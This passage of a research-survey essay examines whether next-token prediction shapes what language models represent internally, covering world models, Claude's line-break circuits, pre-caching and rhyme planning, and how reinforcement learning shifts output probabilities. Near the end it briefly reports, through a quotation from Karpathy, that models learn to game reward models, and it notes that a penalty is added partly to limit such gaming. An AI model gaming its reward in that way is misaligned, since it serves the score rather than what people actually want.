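They then trained transformers on taxi rides in Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. A model trained on the shortest routes found the shortest path between new pairs of intersections 97% of the time, and a linear probe could identify its current intersection with 91% accuracy. But the model scored only 0.10 out of 1 on a test of whether it recognized that two routes to the same intersection leave a driver with the same options. When the researchers reconstructed maps from their models' routes, they found impossible streets, including some that would have needed flyovers to cross others.

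These flaws mattered when the model had to leave its usual route. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 10% of its turns with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability, the share of routes that reached the destination legally fell from 99% to 6%. The researchers found similar inconsistencies in language models that solved puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 got every fully specified puzzle right, but it scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treats different clues as equivalent when they leave the same possibilities open. The Othello network that Li and Nanda examined did well on tests of this kind.

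In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked what networks draw on when they learn a new task. They trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force between a planet and its sun, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its answers. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the mass of only one body and not on distance. A comparison model that received the masses, relative positions and velocities did recover Newton's law. Evidently the original network could predict orbits accurately without that law, as Kepler did before Newton explained them.

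The researchers also tested Othello networks. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned the networks on a small number of examples, and checked whether the networks gave the same label to different games that led to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello did so about 70% of the time, no more often than one that had never seen the game. The trained networks also tended to confuse different boards when those boards allowed the same next moves. This fits a later finding in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) that squares irrelevant to the next move get no direct training signal and are encoded more weakly in the network.

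These results are compatible with the editing experiments. Nanda and colleagues tested the network on the task it was trained for, while the fine-tuning tests change its weights and measure what it learns from a few examples. A network can rely on an encoding of the board to predict moves even if it learns an easier way to fit new labels during fine-tuning. But the results weaken Sutskever's argument that predicting well requires a model of the process behind the data, since the planet network predicted almost perfectly, apparently without one.

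### How Claude decides where to break a line

Othello networks are toy models, but researchers have also traced a complete behaviour in a commercial language model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a maximum line width, as in old emails and court rulings. At the end of a line, the model has to predict a line break, which is a token like any other, so the task is literally next-token prediction.

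Predicting line breaks in fixed-width text is harder than it looks, because the model receives tokens as numbers, with no indication of how many characters each one contains or how wide the lines are. In one example, lines have at most 50 characters and the current line has 42, which leaves room for eight. The likely next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should predict a line break.

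To make this prediction, the model first uses attention heads in its early layers to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The residual stream represents this total as a position along a curve that twists through six dimensions, and the maximum line width as a position along a similar curve. Other attention heads rotate one curve against the other so that each total lines up with a slightly larger width, so these heads respond when the line is nearly full. Each head responds most strongly at a different distance from the edge, and together they give a precise estimate of the space left. In later layers, the space left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular directions, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

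Gurnee and colleagues explain the curves as a compromise. A separate direction for each count up to 150 would take up too much room in the residual stream, while a single straight line would put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart. The model can also compare two curves by rotating one of them, which is impossible with straight lines.

The researchers tested this account by changing the model's activity. Removing the six-dimensional part had a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the code for 42 characters with the code for another number changed whether the model predicted "aluminum" or a line break. The researchers also created a kind of optical illusion by inserting "@@" into the aluminum example. Files that list changes to computer code use this string as a marker, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting it diverted these heads'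 attention and disrupted the line break prediction, while most other pairs of characters had only a moderate effect.

Someone could have deduced in advance that any system that breaks lines correctly has to combine the line width, the characters already used and the length of the next word. But an ordinary program would do this by subtracting one whole number from another, and nothing in the task suggests rotating curves. Gurnee and colleagues began by probing for the quantities they expected to find, which they report "turned out poorly". They didn't know at first that they should separate the line width from the current count, or that the width would appear only at line breaks. A linear probe for the count accounts for 98.5% of its variation, which could easily have led them to conclude that the model stores the count along a straight line.

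Astral Codex Ten cites this study in support of the boundary claim. The study is good evidence against the process reading, because a table of which tokens tend to come before a line break could not adapt to a new line width, whereas Claude adapts by about the third line. But the study covers only one behaviour, and the researchers recommend choosing behaviours that a model performs consistently well, since these are more likely to have a clear mechanism. They also left some steps unexplained, including how the model settles on a width when earlier lines have different lengths.

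### One objective, several algorithms

Networks trained on the same task can calculate the answer in different ways, so the objective does not determine the mechanism. Experiments with modular addition show this. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes small networks trained to add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. The networks arranged the numbers in circles, but different networks used the circles in different ways to calculate the sum.

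Some networks used the Clock algorithm, which adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. Other networks used the Pizza algorithm, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies on the line through 7 and 1. So does the midpoint between 11 and 3, which also add up to 2, and every other sum has its own line. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, where all the lines cross. Pizza networks get around this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

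Small changes to a network's settings or its random starting weights could change which algorithm it learned, and some networks used more than one at once. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that these solutions are all versions of one more abstract algorithm. The number of algorithms therefore depends partly on how much detail is used to tell them apart. But predicting which pairs of numbers a particular network would handle poorly requires the details.

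Networks with the same loss can also differ in how well they do on other tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict hidden words in artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Among models that reached this minimum, larger ones did better on other tasks, as did those that kept training after the loss stopped falling. The better models tended to have weights that could change slightly without raising the loss much, and the paper proves that the random noise in standard training favours such weights. The training procedure therefore selects among networks with equal loss.

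Even a complete record of a network's weights and activity may not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) examines networks that calculate simple logical functions and are small enough for researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour, and several algorithms passed the usual causal tests. The tests still rule out many candidates, so a successful intervention, like the Othello edits, supports an explanation, but it doesn't prove that no other explanation fits.

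### Predicting a network's internal states in advance

In one case, researchers predicted what they would find inside a network from the structure of its data. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from random processes with hidden states. They reasoned that the best possible predictor would track how likely each hidden state is.

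Suppose a process is always in state A or state B. It writes "x" 90% of the time in A and 30% of the time in B, and after each token it switches states with 10% probability. An observer who starts with even odds between A and B and sees "x" should raise the probability of A to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 0.75. The possible switch then lowers it to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. The probability that the next token is "x" is 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3, or 0.72. A perfect predictor's output matches the result of repeating this update after every token.

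With two hidden states, one number is enough to describe what the observer should believe. With three, the description is a point in a triangle, and for one of the processes that Shai and colleagues used, the possible points form a fractal. They calculated this fractal from the process alone. When they trained a transformer on next-token prediction and fitted a linear map from its residual stream to the triangle, the same fractal appeared.

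For that process, the next-token probabilities are enough to work out the observer's beliefs, so the fractal might appear in any network that gets the probabilities right. The researchers therefore also tried a process in which different beliefs can lead to the same next-token probabilities. The network still distinguished these beliefs, although the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined activity from several layers.

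This is evidence against a strong version of the boundary claim, because knowing the task told the researchers something specific about the inside of the network. But they needed to know the exact process that generated the data, and nobody knows that process for English. They predicted what information the network would contain and how it would be arranged, but not how the network would calculate it. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) investigates that calculation. The ideal observer updates its beliefs one token at a time, but attention handles earlier tokens in parallel, so a transformer with a single layer can only approximate the ideal update. The approximation produces a distinctive shape, which the researchers could explain only by taking the architecture into account.

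### What the objective, the data and the architecture constrain

The objective and the data together determine which probabilities training pushes a network towards. The objective also seems to affect how the network arranges information. In *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with identical designs on an artificial language. One learned to predict the next token, and another learned to judge whether sentences were grammatical. The researchers measured how differently each network represented pairs of items from the language, then correlated the two sets of measurements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the networks arranged the language in the same way, but it was only about 0.08 in both hidden layers.

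Knowing that a network was trained to predict the next token may therefore help us infer something about its internal organization, at least in contrast to a network trained to judge grammar. But Yang and colleagues caution that their networks also differed in their inputs and labels, so the objective may not explain all of the difference. Even if changing the objective changes the internal organization, many organizations could still be compatible with each objective.

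Changing the data can matter as much. The taxi model trained on shortest routes almost always failed when it had to make frequent detours, but one trained on random walks through the same streets still produced valid routes every time with detours at 10% of turns. Li and colleagues also trained an Othello network on championship games. When Vafa and colleagues tested it, it usually failed to recognize when different openings had led to the same board, and it failed immediately when it had to continue from unusual moves. Experts avoid bad moves, so their games cover fewer kinds of position than random play does. The championship collection was also much smaller, with about 140,000 games compared with 20 million random ones, so the lack of variety may not be the only reason for these failures.

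Some findings hold across very different networks. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), even transformers with one layer and one attention head learn a linear code for the Othello board, and the code gets stronger in deeper networks. Other findings vary between networks. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for curves like Claude's in three open models from the Gemma and Qwen families. They found the curves for quantities that a model can work out from individual tokens, but the code was often more complicated or incoherent for quantities that require combining information from several positions. The rotation was 4 to 10 times stronger in the Qwen model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks.

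In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network with the same objective and the same data, which recorded the movements of an object that can go left, go right or stay still along a row of five positions. Every network's top prediction was always a legal move. The researchers then fine-tuned the networks on random labels for the positions, as they had done with Othello boards, and checked whether different sequences of moves that ended in the same position received the same label. The labels matched 78% of the time for an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, and 48% of the time for a transformer.

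## Why do models trained on the next token represent things that matter only later?

Next-token training scores one prediction at a time, but it doesn't limit models to looking one token ahead. Each prediction draws on what the network computed at earlier positions, so training also adjusts those earlier computations, even when they didn't help predict the token right after them. Some language models represent a rhyme before they write the line that ends with it. But next-token training can teach a network a shortcut that keeps it from learning to look ahead.

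Sometimes a model has to look ahead just to get the next token right. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the example of Claude answering "What do you call someone who studies the stars?" with "An astronomer". The choice between "A" and "An" depends on the word that follows, so a network that already represents "astronomer" has a lower loss on "An". Networks also compute information that doesn't help with the next token at all, because of how training handles a whole passage.

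### How later losses change earlier computations

In the text "The keys to the cabinet are", the network predicts "to" in the column for "keys", and it hardly matters for this prediction that "keys" is plural. Three positions later, in the column for "cabinet", the network has to predict "are", and attention can bring in information from the column for "keys". Backpropagation traces the loss on "are" back through every calculation that contributed to the prediction, including those in the column for "keys". If a small change to the weights would make "are" more likely by making that column mark the plural more clearly, training pushes the weights in that direction.

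Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, express this in a formula by imagining that each position i has its own copy θᵢ of the weights. If ℓⱼ is the loss at position j, the gradient that training follows is

∇ℓ = Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i describe how the calculations at position i affect the prediction made there, and those with j > i describe how they affect later predictions. A passage of 64 tokens has 64 terms with j = i and 2,016 with j > i, although many of the j > i terms may be tiny.

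Wu and colleagues call it pre-caching when a model computes something at one position that is irrelevant there but useful later. To measure it, they compare ordinary training with myopic training, which removes all the terms with j > i. A myopic network can still use attention to read earlier columns, but the loss on "are" can no longer change what the network computes at "keys".

They also designed a task that rewards preparation. At each position, the network receives a random number x. Usually it only has to repeat x, but occasionally it has to add up sin(10x) for the ten previous numbers. A small two-layer network can't easily calculate ten sines at once, but it can calculate one at every position and add them up when needed. The network learned to do this even when sums came up only 1% of the time and about 90% of the sines were never used. Probes could read sin(10x) after its first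 layer. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 under myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero.

### Features that are useless for the next token

Rofin and colleagues study where individual features come from. They call a feature useless for the next token if a network could predict that token as well as possible without computing it. They divide the training signal for a feature in a given column into three parts. Direct learning is the signal from the loss on the very next token. Pre-caching is the signal from the losses on later tokens, whose predictions draw on this column through attention. Circuit sharing is all the signal that doesn't pass through the feature's column at that layer. It still affects the feature because the network uses the same weights at every position, so weights trained to compute something where it is useful will also compute it where it isn't.

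Their Majority task shows how this works. Each text starts with ten random letters chosen from A, B and C, and continues with ten copies of whichever letter was most common (or a random mix, if letters tied). For example, the first half might be

B A C B B A C B A B

B appears five times, so the second half is all Bs. After four letters, B is already the most common, but this doesn't help predict the fifth letter, which is random. The network can't use the most common letter to predict the next one until it has read all ten.

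Networks trained in the ordinary way still tracked the leading letter through the random half. To find out why, Rofin and colleagues blocked pre-caching with myopic training and circuit sharing by giving the network separate weights for the two halves. Probes read the leading letter more reliably when the researchers allowed either mechanism than when they blocked both.

In a harder version, the second half repeats the letter that most often followed A, which in this example is C. One layer has to mark each letter that comes right after an A, and the next layer has to find the most common marked letter. The marks don't help predict the random letters, so the network would learn to make them only through pre-caching. Networks trained myopically never learned this task.

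The same analysis helps explain why Othello networks represent some squares less clearly than others. Rofin and colleagues trained a network on Othello games and fitted probes for the board. They then repeated the training with the same starting weights and data, and measured how far each part of the signal moved the network towards its final code for the board. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, where positive numbers mean movement towards the final code:

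| Source of training signal | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The network learns to represent squares that don't affect the next move mainly through circuit sharing. It uses the same weights for every move, and a square that is irrelevant now may matter at some point in another game. Much of what looks like preparation for later moves is therefore a by-product of this sharing. The measurements cover only 16 central squares in one network, so the exact proportions may not carry over to other networks.

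### What pre-caching does in stories and code

Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny transformers on children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. The loss is in natural-logarithm units, so the myopic networks typically gave the correct token less than half as much probability as the normally trained networks did.

Probes for simple syntax, namely parts of speech and grammatical relations, worked about as well on the myopic networks as on the ordinary ones. Pre-caching seemed to matter more for a feature that recorded how far into the story a token was. The networks received only 64-token excerpts, so they had to infer that position from what was happening in the text.

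Repeating the training of a large model would cost too much, so the researchers used a rougher method on the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into thousands of features. They removed one feature at a time at a single token, then measured the ratio of the effect on later predictions to the effect on the next one. A high ratio suggests that pre-caching contributed more to the feature, at least near the end of training.

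Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were more common at both extremes. This makes some sense for code, where one symbol often determines the next and an opening bracket can matter many lines later. Gemma wrote more code and punctuation when the researchers strengthened features with a high ratio, but not when they strengthened features with a low one. OpenAI models described and categorized the features, so some labels are probably wrong.

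### Claude's planned rhymes

Pre-caching explains how a network can store something for later use, but the stored information is a plan only if it represents something the model is going to write. The best-known evidence of such a plan comes from rhyming couplets. Anthropic says its researchers had guessed that Claude wrote "word-by-word without much forethought" and chose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

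Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, the researchers found active features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also influenced the words before the rhyme. They made "like" more probable, and "like" leads naturally to a comparison with a rabbit.

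When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude became more likely to end the line with "habit", and it changed the words before it to fit. When they suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", Claude ended the line with "green" even though it doesn't rhyme. Adding the feature had an effect only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended the line with the researchers' chosen word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for instance, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

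The suppression results are the stronger evidence. Adding "green" shows that Claude can write towards a word researchers insert, but removing the "rabbit" feature changes the line only if Claude was already using it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They don't know whether Claude wrote the others without a plan or their tools missed it. They also estimate that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

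### How many models plan, and how far ahead?

Claude 3.5 Haiku had gone through post-training, so its planning might not have come from next-token prediction. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. The paper splits planning into forward planning, in which a model represents some property of a word it will write later, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

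To change a rhyme, researchers averaged a model's internal activity over lines ending in words like "sick", did the same for words like "pain", and added the difference at a single token near the end of the first line. Before the change, Gemma 2 9B had followed a line about a brick house with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". Afterwards, it favoured "enduring sun and rain". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the original rhyme had without the change.

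One test of backward planning removed the first line of a rhyming couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in that word. Nothing in the remaining text called for a rhyme. All the models still produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have made that rhyme more likely. Base models did this too, although post-trained versions generally scored higher. Pretraining alone can therefore produce some planning, and later training may strengthen it.

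Maar and colleagues' claim that planning is a universal mechanism seems too strong, because in most of their models the change worked well only on the last word of the first line. A model could pass this test by attending to that word when it produces the rhyme, without having represented the rhyme in advance. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested this by replacing a model's internal state at one token with the state from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, replacing the state at the line break switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, this had almost no effect, but replacing the state at the last word of the first line worked well.

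Probes could read information about the rhyme at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma seemed to rely on it there. The 63% figure comes from just five pairs of prompts and varied a lot between them, though the contrast with the other two models is clear.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) required evidence of both forward and backward planning, and found it in a simpler task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an", because the word after it is "accountant". Qwen3 14B got "an" right more than 80% of the time in sentences like this, while the two smallest Qwen3 models always wrote "a". Removing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

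Steering the larger Qwen3 models to a new rhyme in couplets worked about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The models typically generated most of the second line without much planning, then used the earlier text to find the rhyme near the end of the line.

This can be consistent with what Maar and colleagues found, even though their models also included Qwen3, because their test removes only the last word of the second line. A model that plans just the last few words can pass it. Hanna and Ameisen found signs of this short-range planning in a minority of couplets. For instance, features for "night" became active before a model wrote "in the night". Many models may therefore plan a short phrase, but the evidence for planning a whole line is strongest for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 3 27B.

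### Breadcrumbs in ordinary text

Researchers can often use probes to predict tokens beyond the next one, but this alone doesn't show planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far in advance, even though the task requires no planning.

Wu and colleagues' alternative explanation, the breadcrumbs hypothesis, is that the features that best help predict the present token also happen to help predict later ones. For example, if a model represents that a passage is about astronomy, this makes "telescope" more likely both now and ten words later. On this view, each column contains information useful for later tokens, even though training never adjusted it for that purpose.

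They tested the hypothesis by training networks with GPT-2's smallest design from scratch:

| Network | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier columns | 5.33 |

The myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier columns, so most of that benefit doesn't depend on pre-caching. The loss fell only to 3.26 when a new network read the ordinary network's earlier columns and used all its own computation to predict the next token. Preparing for later tokens therefore worsened the ordinary network's prediction of the next one only slightly.

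Wu and colleagues found that pre-caching became more important as models grew, up to 2.8 billion parameters, the largest size they tested. So size can't explain why myopic training hurt the tiny story networks so much more than GPT-2. The difference may come from the kind of text or the length of training.

Rofin and colleagues found further support for breadcrumbs in Gemma 2. They trained a simple linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and checked which features it relied on. If pre-caching made these predictions possible, the map should have relied most on features with large effects on later tokens. It relied more on features that mainly affected the next token.

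These findings are compatible with the evidence for planned rhymes because they concern different tasks. Ma and Rui saw both patterns with similar probes. On ordinary text, the probes got worse with distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from token frequency. In couplets, the rhyming word was also about eight tokens past the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better. The first line of a couplet narrows down how the second can end, whereas ordinary text rarely determines a particular word so far ahead.

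Pre-caching also differs from planning. A network that marks each letter after an A is pre-caching, but the mark contains no information about which letter the network will write. A model can, however, learn to plan "accountant" from direct learning alone, because representing the word lowers the loss on "an". The same could be true of rhymes. Poets choose words that lead up to a rhyme, so a model that represents a likely rhyme can predict those words better.

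### A path-finding task that next-token training fails to teach

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a task where next-token training fails to teach a network to look ahead usefully. Several paths lead out from a starting point, and the network has to write the one that reaches a given goal. Suppose there are two paths, 5→2→9→4 and 5→7→1→8. The network receives all six links in random order, along with the start, 5, and the goal, 8. It should answer "5, 7, 1, 8".

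The problem is easy to solve backwards, because the only link to 8 comes from 1 and the only link to 1 comes from 7. A network that writes forwards has to work out the path before its first step, because it has no choices left after that.

During training, the program gives the network the correct answer so far, which is called teacher forcing. To predict 1 after "5, 7", the network only has to find the link that starts at 7, and it can predict 8 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

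The losses on 1 and 8 might have trained the network to work out the path in advance, through pre-caching. But once the shortcut brings those losses close to zero, they send almost no training signal back to earlier positions. Only the loss on 7 still rewards finding the whole path, and it doesn't fall if the network gets only part of the method right. If the solution takes four steps and the network could learn any of ten operations for each, only one of 10,000 combinations works.

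Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and a Mamba network, which uses a different architecture, on 200,000 examples. The networks fitted the training examples, but on new graphs they did no better than picking a path at random, which gives about 20% accuracy with five paths. When the researchers supplied a wrong first step, the networks almost always followed that path to its end. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reproduces the failure on graphs of various sizes.

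The mistake comes at the first step, so LeCun's argument about compounding errors doesn't apply here. The objective favours the right answer. With two paths, guessing adds one bit to the loss on each new graph. A network that solved the problem would therefore have a lower loss, but training doesn't find that network.

The failure disappears when the network writes the path backwards, because each step then follows from the one before. Training still uses teacher forcing and next-token loss, so the improvement comes from the order of the text. A model that could write notes before answering could work out the path backwards in them. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried replacing the correct steps in the input with blanks, which removes the shortcut. Their networks then solved some of the easier graphs, but usually couldn't fit even the training examples.

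Later work has found more reliable remedies. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that on graphs with two paths, training a network to predict one extra token raised accuracy from 50% to 100%, given enough examples. The trained networks still wrote one token at a time. On logic puzzles that require finding true or false values to satisfy a list of conditions, training networks to predict seven tokens raised accuracy from 10% to 87%.

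In a simplified two-layer network, multi-token training produced the backward method, in which the first layer attended to the goal and the second found the point before it. Ordinary training did not produce this pattern in the same architecture, so the training objective affected the mechanism in this case.

Huang and colleagues also tried graphs that branch at every step, where the correct answer so far doesn't reveal the next step. On these graphs, ordinary next-token training began to work as they added data or made the network larger, although multi-token training still did better in most cases. This suggests the shortcut is a large part of the problem, but not all of it.

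Other remedies change what the network has to predict. *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports success with an objective that doesn't depend on reading from left to right. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), networks also learned to predict the order in which later tokens would appear. Only this method solved graphs with five paths of length five; the others tested there, including multi-token prediction, failed. Such results are hard to compare across papers because, as *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) points out, some researchers generate new graphs throughout training, which makes the task easier than learning from the original 200,000 examples.

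Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. An author may choose a backstory because it will resolve a conflict, but a model in training is given the conflict and backstory before it predicts the resolution. It could learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to set them up. They haven't tested this, and ordinary prose gives a network many more kinds of clues than a list of links does.

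Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may also help explain why smaller models fail to plan for "an". If a model gives "a" too much probability during training, the mistake increases its loss only at that token. The training program then supplies "an", and the model can still predict "accountant". A model that trains on its own output has to continue from the wrong article, so this kind of training may encourage planning more.

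## Is a model still a next-token predictor after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

After post-training, a language model still outputs a probability for every possible next token, so its interface is still that of a next-token predictor. But its developers have also trained it to produce responses that score well, and the probabilities it gives to those responses are no longer forecasts of what a writer wrote. Researchers disagree about how much this kind of training adds to what the base model could already do.

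### What Piper and her critics disagree about

Piper's reply to Harper in The Argument relies partly on a demonstration with the base version of GPT-2. She asked it a question about the president in 1880, both plainly and with an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter. GPT-2 treated the instruction as the start of a passage and continued it with a description of a Mrs. Taylor who "buried the old question among the old documents". Chatbots at least attempt the poem. Piper concludes that almost all of chatbots' intelligent behaviour comes from training after the next-token stage.

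Post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, so it is a little misleading to think of the later stages as extra layers on top of a next-token predictor. Astral Codex Ten attributes this view to critics like the commenter who objected that later training only shifts the predictions. That commenter also wrote that "almost all the information in the LLM is embedded in the base model".

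The two sides interpret the phrase differently, but they also disagree on the factual question of which stage of training the abilities come from.

The GPT-2 demonstration is weak evidence on that question. GPT-2 is a poor predictor, as Piper acknowledges, and typing a question on its own does little to make an answer the likely continuation for a base model. An answer becomes the likely continuation if the text looks like a quiz with several questions already answered. OpenAI got GPT-3 to do arithmetic this way, without any post-training.

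Piper also points out that chatbots can write deliberately surprising text, which seems odd for a system that only produces likely tokens. But a surprising sentence is likely to follow a request for one, so a good enough predictor should be able to write it too.

### How developers train a base model further

Instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses, normally uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. The model is still learning to predict existing text, although people or other models wrote that text for use in training. "Next-token predictor" therefore still describes how the model is trained at this stage.

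In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes several responses to a request, and people say which they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give preferred responses higher scores, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. According to UT Austin's *How models are made*, people preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. That result concerns helpfulness on one set of requests, so it is weak evidence about general ability.

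The reward model only approximates what people want. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2024), called it "just a vibe check" and warned that language models quickly learn to game it. He added that nobody had convincingly demonstrated large-scale reinforcement learning with real rewards on open-ended tasks.

By December 2025, Karpathy was describing reinforcement learning on checkable tasks as the major new stage of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). A program gives the reward, such as 1 for a correct final answer to a maths problem and 0 for an incorrect one. Nobody has to write out the steps of a solution. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25, so training makes those two more likely and the other six less likely.

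### What the reward does to the probabilities

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, partly to limit gaming. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the base model gives to a whole response y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. The objective is to maximize

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the expected reward. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new model's responses, and β sets how much departing from the base model costs. (In practice π₀ is often an instruction-tuned model.) The best possible solution is

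π(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the base model gives a hasty wrong answer with probability 0.9 and a careful right answer with probability 0.1. The rewards are 0 and 3, and β is 1. The wrong answer gets a weight of 0.9 × e⁰ = 0.9, and the right answer gets 0.1 × e³ = 2.01. Dividing by their sum, 2.91, gives new probabilities of about 0.31 and 0.69. The penalty explains why the model doesn't give the right answer every time:

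| Model | Probability of right answer | Expected reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged base model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Solution of the formula | 0.69 | 2.07 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| Always answers correctly | 1.00 | 3.00 | 2.30 | 0.70 |

The chain rule turns these probabilities for whole responses into next-token probabilities. A token's new probability is its base probability times the average of exp(r/β) over everything the base model might write after it, divided by the same average before the token was chosen. If only the careful answer begins with "Let", the probability of "Let" rises from 0.1 to 0.1 × 20.1/2.91, or 0.69. So Piper's critic is right that training shifts next-token probabilities, but the size of each shift depends on the reward the whole response is likely to receive.

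Real training only approximates this solution, and some developers leave out the penalty, as Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did when they compared six algorithms in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Without the penalty, only the starting point and the model's own sampled responses keep training close to the base model.

### What the new probabilities mean

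Someone could check the base model's 0.9 by collecting texts that begin the same way and counting how often the hasty answer follows. The 0.69 can't be checked this way, since it depends on choices the developers made. If they doubled the rewards, it would rise to 0.98 even though the texts stayed the same. Saying that the model now predicts what an ideal assistant would write makes the prediction impossible to get wrong, because the only examples of that assistant's writing are the model's own responses.

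On ordinary text, the model may still predict much as it did before post-training. A commenter on Byrnes (2026), *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, relays a researcher's summary that post-trained models stay close to their base models on pretraining data.

Rewarding correct answers can also stop a model's probabilities from matching how often it is right. Suppose that, given the information available to the model, one answer has a 70% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance, and the base model gives them those probabilities. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.1, the formula raises the first answer's probability to 99%, though it is still correct only 70% of the time. Training with this reward leads to overconfidence because always choosing the more likely answer earns the highest average reward. This may partly explain why GPT-4's probabilities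 matched its accuracy less well after reinforcement learning.

### What the base model still contributes

In the formula, the base model's probability multiplies everything else, so a response with a base probability of one in a million needs an r/β about 14 higher than that of the alternatives to reach even odds. This fits the finding that o1 still did better when the right answer was a likely piece of text.

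Byrnes argues that pretraining accounts for most of what language models can do. He imagines a task that a random text generator would complete with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Pretraining raises that to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. Measured in bits, pretraining contributes 322 and reinforcement learning about 10. But bits are a poor measure of usefulness, because a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time is useless for most purposes. Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning matters a great deal in practice. One commenter asks why companies would otherwise spend 20% or more of their computing power on it.

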